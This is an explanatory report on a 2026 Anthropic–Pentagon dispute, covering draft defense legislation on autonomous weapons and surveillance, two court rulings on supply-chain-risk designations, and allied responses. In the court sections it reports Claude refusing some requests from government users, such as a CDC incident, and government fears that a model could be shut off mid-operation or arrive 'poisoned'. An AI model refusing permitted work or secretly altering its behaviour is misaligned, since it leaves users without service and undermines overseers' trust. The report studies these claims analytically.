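The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, sent the bill to the full Senate on 15 June, according to GovInfo's *S. 4784* (2026). The bill would turn the directive's main standard into law by requiring the Pentagon to ensure that personnel "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require systems that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

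The bill also requires that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon must give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. It must also operate within international law, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's own policy.

The provisions would make the existing review a legal requirement, with detailed criteria for testing. The Pentagon would also have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes a description of the provisions that includes "prohibited uses" as well as standards and tests. Bloomberg Law describes the most important prohibition for Anthropic as a ban on using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States.

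### How the House version differs

The House bill would require the Pentagon to write better rules but let it decide most of their content. In a subcommittee draft from May, Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the defense secretary a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies. A later House draft, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, would also require the Pentagon to preserve "existing human command responsibility" and to identify who authorises, supervises and can stop each use of force.

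| Subject | Senate committee's text | House Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Congress, in the statute | The Pentagon, within a year |
| Human role | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility" | Preserve existing command responsibility and identify the people who hold it |
| Stopping a weapon | Supervision, a way to intervene or shut down, and fail-safes | "Realistic and combat-effective" rules for intervention and override |
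| Records | Data and logic behind target selection | "Appropriate" requirements for auditing and tracing decisions |
| Nuclear launch | AI may not make the decision | No ban |
| Surveillance in the United States | Ban on monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting individuals | No ban |

The House section repeatedly uses words such as "appropriate" and "operationally responsive," which would let the Pentagon adopt either strict or loose rules. It explicitly allows current operations to continue while officials revise the policy. Another section of the draft sets a goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, which would leave little time for testing.

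One advantage of the House text is that it explicitly covers AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions about force, even if the AI never controls a weapon. Anthropic's two limits allowed that use. A person who approves hundreds of AI-selected targets in a day may have little time to examine each one, so rules for these systems could affect more strikes than a ban on fully autonomous weapons would. The House text would also require reports to Congress at least twice a year through 2032, including on which systems and uses the Pentagon had approved or restricted.

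A sensible argument for leaving the details to the Pentagon is that Congress passes laws slowly, and a technical rule that suits today's models may make no sense in three years. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that if Congress does write detailed rules, it could make them expire after one or two years, which would force legislators to review them. However, an expiring rule would not give a company lasting protection, because it would lapse unless a later Congress renewed it.

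### Would the Senate text ban weapons that choose their own targets?

Anthropic's weapons limit would stop the Pentagon from using Claude to run a drone that circles over enemy territory for an hour, looks for mobile missile launchers and attacks any it finds. An officer would choose the area, the time and the type of target before launching the drone, but nobody would approve the individual attacks.

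The Senate text would probably let the military use the drone once it had passed its tests and the review. Under Sayler's reading, the officer's decisions before launch could satisfy the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The manufacturer would have to add a way to call off the attack, a feed of monitoring data and a record of how the drone selected its targets.

Bloomberg Law reports that the bill essentially bans lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is hard to think of a weapon that would clearly fail this test, because somebody always has to decide to deploy it. "Ultimate human responsibility" doesn't require a human to decide on each killing either, since an officer can be responsible for a death without having decided that this particular person should die.

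The requirement for a way to intervene could have more effect. If the enemy jams the radio link, nobody can call the drone back. A strict reader of the law might conclude that the military can't use the drone where it expects jamming. A lenient reader might say that the drone has the required abort function, even if it won't always work. The Pentagon's lawyers would be the first to interpret the requirement, and they would be advising the department that wanted the weapon.

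The directive lets the deputy secretary waive the review in an emergency. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text doesn't mention this waiver, so it also isn't clear whether the deputy secretary could still skip the review, which is one of the bill's main protections.

The bill does more to address Amodei's worry about unreliable models than to enact the weapons limit. The Senate text would require the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that systems work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts. Demanding tests could keep today's language models out of fully autonomous weapons for years without a permanent ban. But the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

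The bill also would not satisfy the large majority in ITIF's poll who wanted a human to make the final decision to kill. The Senate text would let a human make an earlier decision and leave the final one to the weapon.

### Would it ban the analysis of bought data?

The surveillance clause comes much closer to Anthropic's limit. Suppose a Pentagon office buys a year of phone location records for an American city and asks a model to list everybody who regularly attends political protests. The model would be tracking and profiling individuals in the United States. As Bloomberg Law describes the clause, this would be illegal however the office obtained the records.

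The clause appears to go further than Anthropic did in some respects. It protects foreigners in the country as well as Americans, and it covers more than mass surveillance. On that description, even using AI to follow one person could break the law.

A request would be harder to judge if the office asked the model to find unusual patterns of movement in the records without naming anyone, and an analyst then looked up the people behind the patterns. Officials could argue that the AI had studied a dataset and that a human had done the profiling. A more specific law would make this argument harder to defend. OpenAI's amended contract, for instance, refers directly to commercially bought personal data.

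The clause's broad wording could also lead to exceptions that weaken it. The military guards bases inside the United States and investigates spies in its own ranks, and it will want to use AI for both, so negotiators would have a good reason to exempt this work. But an exception for "national security" or "lawful intelligence activities" might restore most of what the Pentagon gave up, because officials would probably describe a large surveillance programme in those terms.

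The clause is also part of a set of rules for the military. The National Security Agency belongs to the Pentagon, so it would presumably have to comply. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security are outside the Pentagon, so a ban that covers only the Pentagon would not stop them from analysing purchased data with AI.

Enforcement would be difficult too. People rarely learn that a classified system has analysed their records, so few would know they had grounds to sue. A statute would still help suppliers, because a company that had accepted an "any lawful use" term could refuse to assist with banned surveillance without breaching its contract. The company would first have to find out what the military was doing, and OpenAI, which keeps its own cleared staff involved, would have a better chance of that than Anthropic did.

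### Could a weak law make a refusal harder to defend?

The Arms Control Association thinks the Senate text largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. Its bill also provides for a combatant command, one of the military's top-level headquarters, for robotic and autonomous systems. In its summary, the committee presents this as a way to encourage the Pentagon "to adopt the future of warfare".

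Congress can want more autonomous weapons and still want them tested, supervised and easy to switch off. For people who mainly worry about weapons malfunctioning, the Senate text would be an improvement on a directive that officials can rewrite.

But a permissive law would weaken Anthropic's argument. Michael's complaint that the company was going beyond what Congress had passed was fairly weak while Congress had hardly considered the question. If Congress debated autonomous weapons, set conditions for using them and chose not to ban them, Michael would have a much stronger claim that the elected government had decided the matter. Anthropic could still decline to sell Claude for such weapons, because a law that permits the Pentagon to use something doesn't oblige anyone to supply it. But the company could no longer say it was filling a gap until legislators acted.

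By contrast, if the Senate clause became law, Anthropic's first limit, on surveillance, would mostly repeat a rule the Pentagon already had to follow, and punishing a company for insisting on it would look absurd.

The bill may also make it easier for the Pentagon to replace a developer that refuses its demands. *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) has one section titled "Ensuring competition in artificial intelligence procurement" and another on including alternative models in the department's generative AI platform. If the Pentagon can easily change suppliers, it has less need to force any one of them to cooperate, though it could still punish one as a warning to the others.

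### How the bill stalled

On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill in protest against the Trump administration's handling of the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The vote to begin debate was 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) shows that the Republican leader, John Thune, kept open the option of another vote, and that senators made several more motions to take up the bill before the end of the month.

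Democrats had written most of the AI rules, so they were holding up their own proposals. That was reasonable if they thought the war mattered more or expected to get the AI rules later. But it shows that when the rules depend on a bill this large, even legislators who agree with a company's position may put something else first, as voters do.

The House passed its version of the defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026) describes the vote as largely along party lines. The bill also had a voting bill attached, so the two chambers had another dispute to settle before any AI clause could become law.

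Congress had not settled the question by autumn 2026. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House and Senate versions of the defense authorization bill on 15 October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the Senate's was still the one its committee had approved. A week later the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still asking Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to include strong safeguards in the final act.

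Democrats have some power over that final text, because Republicans need 60 votes to bring it to a vote in the Senate. Their support probably matters most for the surveillance ban, because House Section 1513 has no equivalent and negotiators can drop a clause that only one chamber has proposed. The weapons rules are less likely to be dropped, since both versions address the subject, but negotiators could adopt the House approach and let the Pentagon write the standard. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the final wording may differ substantially from either draft. They also expect that some members may try to use the act to override state AI laws, so Democrats might have to choose which parts of their AI policy to defend.

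The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in the November elections, would then lead the committees that write the next bill. They could start from the more specific surveillance bans that the Senate committee did not adopt in June.

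## What did the courts forbid, and what did they allow?

By autumn 2026 Anthropic had won one of its two cases against the government and lost the other. A judge in California struck down Trump's ban on Anthropic across federal agencies, Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all dealings with the company, and the designation under Section 3252. An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under Section 4713. The Pentagon could therefore keep excluding Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors did for it, but it could not make everyone else stop dealing with Anthropic.

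### Why there were two cases

Hegseth made both designations on 3 March, but challenges to them go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026), published the day Anthropic sued, explains that a company that an agency excludes under Section 4713 has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit). No other court may review the exclusion. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

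The judges had little precedent to go on. Lawfare knew of only one earlier publicly reported use of either statute, in September 2025.

Having two designations helped the government because either one was enough to keep Claude out of defence work. Anthropic had to defeat both to get back in.

### Judge Lin's ruling in California

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked all the measures before her with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

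Her main holding was that the government had violated the First Amendment, which forbids officials to punish people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter a person of ordinary firmness from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech, not just that it could have.

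The government's lawyers argued that a company negotiating a contract is not engaged in protected speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had publicly argued about how far the state should use AI for surveillance and killing, which is a matter of public concern even when it arises in a negotiation. The lawyers did not dispute that the punishments would deter an ordinary speaker, so the claim depended on the government's motive.

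Most people who sue for retaliation have to infer the motive from indirect evidence, but Trump and Hegseth had stated theirs publicly. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called the company woke and radical left. They acted the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. Michael's memorandum then cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public. She also doubted that officials who really feared sabotage by Anthropic would have kept negotiating with the company, or spent the spring discussing sensitive uses of its newer model, Mythos.

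The government replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in force for two years while officials cleared the company for classified work and praised its product. In one filing, the government wrote that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the terms.

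That last inference seems too strong. Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, not Anthropic's silence, so a company that refused in private might well have received the designation too. A quiet refusal seems much less likely to have led the president to ban the company from agencies that regulate mortgages and nuclear power plants.

Courts normally give the government more freedom to react to speech by its employees and contractors than to speech by the general public. They weigh the government's interest in running its operations well against the speaker's rights. Lin thought this more lenient test did not apply, because the government had gone far beyond ending a contract and had tried to deter other companies by making an example of Anthropic. She added that Anthropic would have won even under that test. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff 2026), a live blog of the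 30 July hearing, reports that the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

### Why Section 3252 did not fit

Lin also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. She read this to mean covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and not an open disagreement over contract terms. A 2010 Senate report described the danger in much the same way, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". She reasoned that if a supplier became an adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions, the limits Congress had placed on the defense secretary would mean nothing.

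The government kept changing its account of what Anthropic might do. In his memorandum, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, and repeated the warning to the court on 17 March. Anthropic answered that once the Pentagon installs a model, the company cannot change it or shut it down. A new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before anyone can use it. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that a future version might arrive "poisoned". But they also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, which left the Pentagon's lack of trust in the company as the government's only remaining argument.

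Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered one. The law required him to discuss the alternatives in his notices to Congress, but he sent six identical letters without doing so. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it, while negotiating with the company he was assessing.

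The government's lawyers admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority to order contractors not to do any business with Anthropic, but said the court should assume he had not meant what he wrote. Lin refused, because the Pentagon could enforce the order quietly by withholding contracts from companies that ignored it.

The lawsuit had already forced the government to explain the designation's scope, which was much narrower than Hegseth's post had suggested. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The department said they could even use it under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

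Finally, Lin found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment guarantees. Officials had publicly called the company a danger and taken away its right to compete for federal work. They had to give it notice and a chance to respond first unless the matter was urgent, and Lin saw no urgency. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, a Chinese firm that the Pentagon had listed as a military company.

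### What the government could still do

Lin's March injunction expressly allowed the Pentagon to switch to other AI suppliers if it did so lawfully, and her August ruling left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing. She ruled against Trump's ban because he had imposed it as retaliation and without notice. A president with better reasons might still be able to order the whole government to drop a supplier. Lin distinguished the case from a decision earlier in 2026 in which the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, sided with Trump over an executive order affecting federal employees' unions. In that case, hostile remarks appeared in talking points that accompanied the order but not in the order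 itself. The administration would have had a better chance if it had given Anthropic notice and kept the insults out of its orders.

The government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April but never asked for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and it was still on hold in late August. Lin then refused to delay her permanent injunction for even seven days, noting that officials had obeyed the temporary one for five months without identifying any harm. She entered final judgment and cancelled the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). A final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction, so the government would need a separate appeal to overturn the judgment.

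### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic did much worse in Washington from the start. On 11 March it asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the Section 4713 designation while the case went on, and on 8 April three judges refused. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having to manage how the military obtained vital AI during a war. They did agree to hear the case quickly. The docket records no dissent from the refusal, even from Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later sided with Anthropic.

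At the hearing on 19 May, the other two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, doubted that a court could second-guess Hegseth about a technology this unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". But that is equally true of the models the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic's competitors, so the government needed a reason more specific to Anthropic to justify excluding it.

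Katsas and Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion (2026), Katsas noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of principles, which the company calls a constitution, and admits to building in restrictions that block actions it wants to prevent. He wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms ruled out using Claude in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk of the kind the statute covers.

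Section 4713 made this conclusion easier to reach than Section 3252 would have. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The person's aim must be to spy through the product, deny or disrupt its use, or "otherwise manipulate" how it works.

Whether a developer that trains its model to refuse requests is a supply chain risk depends largely on what "otherwise manipulate" means in the definition. Suppose Anthropic trained a new version of Claude to refuse to choose targets, told the Pentagon so, and an officer then asked it to choose one. On a broad reading, Anthropic would be a supply chain risk because it had shaped the product's design so as to deny the officer a function. On a narrow reading, the phrase should cover only conduct as underhand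 as the sabotage and malicious tampering listed before it. The narrow reading seems more natural. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the broad reading could cover the whole industry, and a company's protection would then depend mostly on whether the secretary considered its exclusion necessary.

The facts behind the majority's concern are also less alarming in Lin's account. The government repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one Anthropic makes for national security work, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Michael also said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in the military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop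 the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the punishments that the company had no objection to it.

Still, a military planner can worry about a model that sometimes refuses requests without suspecting bad faith. The two limits existed only in the contract, but Claude's training can also lead it to refuse requests, and nobody can fully predict which ones. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, welcomed the ruling on these grounds, arguing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a good reason to stop buying Claude, but it is less clearly a reason to use a law about sabotage and tampering when, as Notice & Comment observed, the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

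The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. He also found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic it was excluded and why, and had then given it a fair chance to object.

Henderson had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May. In her dissent, she argued that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. (The Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that it did, which must be an error, since that was the majority's position.) Her disagreement matters for other suppliers because it concerns what Congress allowed. If she is right, the Pentagon could not have used Section 4713 against Anthropic even if it had had better evidence and followed every required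 procedure.

### Where the two courts conflict

The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the judges applied different statutes to different measures. The D.C. Circuit did not consider Trump's ban or Hegseth's order to contractors, and Lin could not review the Section 4713 designation.

| Question | Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" | No, the statutes differ |
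| What conduct counts? | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also built-in restrictions that may stop the product working as needed | Mostly a difference between the statutes |
| Was there good evidence of a risk? | No basis to expect sabotage | Ample support for doubting that Claude would perform | Partly |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term | Yes |
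| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No, it should have come first | Yes, prompt notice afterwards was enough | Partly, since Section 4713 has an exception for emergencies |

The judges disagreed most clearly about motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and both seem to be based on Michael's memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's reasons in the Washington case came largely from an undersecretary's memorandum. Lin read Michael's complaints about the press as evidence of retaliation, while Katsas and Rao saw the Pentagon as a buyer that could not get the terms it needed.

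The judges differed partly because they had different speech in mind. Katsas's summary contrasts the refusal with Anthropic's general support for regulating AI, which the company had expressed for years without being punished. Lin focused more on its criticism of the Pentagon during the dispute. They were also judging different acts. The majority's explanation is plausible for a designation that Hegseth had threatened to make if Anthropic refused his terms. It would be much less plausible for the ban and the order to contractors, which went well beyond what the Pentagon needed to protect its own systems.

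Neither court has to follow the other. Unless the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court intervenes, the government can lawfully exclude Anthropic under one statute for much the same behaviour that Lin ruled could not justify excluding it under the other.

### The critics and the request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, in which all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit would reconsider the case. Two days later Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He argued that legislators' statements while writing the law point to quite different threats. He accepted that such statements do not settle what a law means, and judges who care mainly about the text may give them little weight. Anthropic can also argue from the text alone, since the words around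 "manipulate" describe sabotage and malice.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so it was not neutral. But its concern follows directly from the majority's reasoning, because a supplier can avoid sabotaging its products far more easily than it can predict which safety features an official will call manipulation.

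The government responds that the military must control what goes into its own systems. After the April ruling, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, claimed "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He said the armed forces need full access to any Anthropic models they build into sensitive systems. This is a strong argument for letting the Pentagon reject Claude, but Anthropic had never disputed that the Pentagon could do so.

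Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. When Morse wrote on 20 November, the judges had not decided whether to rehear the case. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the panel delayed the effect of its own decision, which is usual while the losing side can still seek a rehearing. The delay did not help Anthropic much, since no court had suspended the Section 4713 designation.

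### What protection a company has when it refuses

The courts protected what Anthropic said more firmly than its refusal to sign. Under Lin's ruling, officials may not punish a company for criticising them in public, whichever statute they use. The Constitution gives the refusal no comparable protection. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could switch to another supplier over the refusal, and the D.C. Circuit allowed the Pentagon to bar Anthropic from subcontracts too.

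The procurement statutes still protect a company that refuses, but how much depends on their exact wording. Lin held that stubbornness in negotiations does not make a supplier an "adversary" under Section 3252. That argument is of little use under Section 4713, where "any person" can pose a risk. Congress could give refusing companies more protection by aligning Section 4713's definition with Section 3252's, a much smaller change than the ban on retaliation that the House committee rejected in March.

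A company's refusal can also be hard to separate from its speech. Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. Officials who want to punish a critic can say they are reacting to the refusal, and if they avoid insulting the company in public, a judge may have little evidence that they are lying. Future administrations can learn this from the California case.

Even so, the difference between the permitted and forbidden measures is worth a great deal of money to Anthropic, which could afford to lose the Pentagon's business far more easily than the business of every company that works for the military. Section 4713 does not let the Pentagon stop a contractor from using Claude in its accounts department. But Lawfare notes that the 2018 act containing Section 4713 could be used to shut a supplier out of all federal contracts, so an administration with more complaints against a supplier would have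 further legal routes to try.

### Did popularity matter to the judges?

Lin does not appear to have relied on public support in her reasoning. She mentions no opinion polls in her 59-page ruling, and neither the retaliation test nor the definition of a supply chain risk depends on what the public thinks.

Outside groups and experts could file briefs in the Washington case, and 15 briefs supported Anthropic. Their signatories included 149 former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only one brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, supported the government, but Anthropic still lost by two votes to one.

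The briefs were more useful in California, where Lin used some of them as evidence. Trade associations described cancelled contracts and frozen partnerships, and 38 people working in AI said the punishments would discourage professional debate. These accounts helped show that the government's actions would deter others from speaking. The government did not dispute this, however, so Lin would probably have reached the same conclusion without the briefs.

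A company's case can weaken if the public responds to a punishment by buying more of its products, because judges may then see less need to act quickly. The government's lawyers argued that Anthropic could not have suffered much because its revenue and valuation had risen. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company by then. But the D.C. Circuit had already refused a stay, partly because it thought the financial risk was contained.

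Publicity helped Anthropic indirectly. The company's First Amendment claim rested on its public statements about the dispute, and those statements provoked public replies from Trump and Hegseth that Lin could quote as evidence of their motive. If Amodei had refused by email and said nothing else, Anthropic could still have challenged the designations under the procurement statutes, but its retaliation claim would have been far weaker.

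The judges' legal outlooks probably mattered more than public opinion. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao. But George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, who dissented, so the judges did not divide strictly by the party of the president who appointed them.

### What the delay cost

Lin's injunction came 27 days after the posts by Trump and Hegseth. That was fast for a court, but defence contractors had already begun reviewing their use of Claude, and many wanted to end it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its non-military work with the Food and Drug Administration.

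Accounts of Anthropic's direct losses differ. The Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company after the designation, but government lawyers told Lin in the summer that agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

Anthropic waited 200 days for a decision from the D.C. Circuit, although the court was supposed to be moving quickly. Two days after the May hearing, the judges asked for more written arguments, and both sides requested an extra week to prepare them. On 4 June Anthropic told the court that it had received the Pentagon's decision on whether to reconsider the designation, three months after the exclusion took effect. The company filed a second petition, evidently against that decision, and had it joined to the first. This led to another round of briefs, which lasted until August. Henderson was the only judge who would have refused it.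 The Pentagon's original 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed more than three weeks before the ruling.

From April, the contradictory rulings left contractors to work out what they could do with Claude while one designation was blocked and the other was in force. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said this created "substantial business uncertainty", according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Cautious companies may go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Hegseth had tried to order something similar in February, and Lin had held that he had no power to do it. Neither court awarded Anthropic any money for the customers it lost in the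 meantime.

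## Did allied governments help?

While Anthropic waited for the courts, it could hope for help from America's allies. They could offer the company offices, investors or contracts abroad, so that it lost less by refusing. They could protest that removing Claude disrupted military systems they shared with the United States. Or they could agree on rules against the uses Anthropic had refused to allow, which would give every supplier a reason to refuse those uses too.

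Britain's response was the clearest. It wanted Anthropic to expand in London. But when the US government cut off foreign access to the company's best models in June 2026, Britain asked for an exemption for itself and did not get one. Most countries say they want binding rules on autonomous weapons, but they have been unable to agree on any, partly because the United States opposes them.

### Britain's invitation

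In spring 2026 British officials drew up proposals to attract Anthropic, ranging from a larger London office to a share listing in both Britain and the US, according to a Financial Times report relayed by National Technology News' *UK targets Anthropic expansion after US defence dispute*. The prime minister's office reportedly backed the plans, and officials expected to present them to Amodei in late May, but they were not announced policy. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, acted more openly. He wrote to Amodei inviting the company to move to London, which he called a "steadfast" base, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. But a mayor cannot award defence contracts or negotiate with Washington.

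In April, Anthropic announced new London office space for 800 people. *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute* (Shehadi, 2026) suggests that this could be a "political signal" to the United States. But Anthropic might well have taken the space without the dispute. It already considered London one of its most important hubs outside America, and it announced the expansion more than a month before officials were due to present their offer. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms, was growing there too.

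In the model described earlier, a friendly foreign government helps mainly by lowering p, the chance that punishment makes the company comply. A company that can hire, sell and raise money elsewhere is less likely to give in. But the proposals reported in the press concerned offices and shares, and would not have replaced the business Anthropic stood to lose from American defence contractors. Losing that business was the main threat to its revenue.

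Britain's interests also differed from Anthropic's. It saw the dispute as a chance to attract investment, so it had little reason to spend political capital on ending it.

### The June export ban

On 12 June the Trump administration barred foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models. *Trump ban on AI access to foreign users* (Alencar, 2026) reports that the administration cited national security and that Anthropic suspended the models. The ban made no exception for allies.

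Downing Street was lobbying the White House for a British exemption within three days, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials signalled almost immediately that there was "zero chance" of one. Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). British lobbying may have added to the pressure, but Washington had refused the exemption Britain asked for.

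An exemption would have given Anthropic some of its foreign customers back. But Britain was asking for access to the models, not for the administration to treat Anthropic fairly. If Britain had complained about Anthropic's treatment, it could even have made an exemption less likely.

The ban also showed that a London office gives an American developer little protection. Britain had spent the spring trying to attract Anthropic, yet the White House could still cut off British users from the company's best models. A share listing in London would not have changed that. If Anthropic had tried to move to Britain altogether, as Khan suggested, the administration could have tried to use export controls to stop the models from leaving.

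Other allies had the same problem. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* describes European governments as frustrated before the summit on 7–8 July. The US government had swung between export controls and wider access for allies to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity work. Yet the subject was expected to barely come up at the official summit. If the United States decides which allies may use a model they badly want, each ally has a reason not to complain publicly.

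Britain could respond by depending less on American companies. In *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Saran (2026) argues that Britain cannot rely on allies, and should fix its startup funding and build more of the technology itself. This might eventually make British governments bolder, but the money would go to Anthropic's competitors.

### Military systems that allies share

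An ally that had built Claude into its military systems would have a more direct reason to object. Brianna Rosen, who runs a cyber and technology policy programme at Oxford, wrote in March in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the designation might cause legal, operational and financial problems for members of NATO and the Five Eyes. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Partners that had integrated Claude into joint programmes would need to know whether they could legally keep using it, who would pay to replace it and how soon Washington might require the change. Britain's defence ministry was exposed because it gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, an American software company that also supplies the Pentagon.

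According to Amodei in Fortune (2026), the designation covered only work done under Pentagon contracts, so a British ministry could keep Claude in its own systems. But if both countries used the same Palantir product and Palantir removed Claude from the Pentagon's version, it would have to maintain a second version for Britain or give Britain the American one. Either could cost British taxpayers money because of a contract dispute in which Britain had no part, which would give the British government a good reason to complain.

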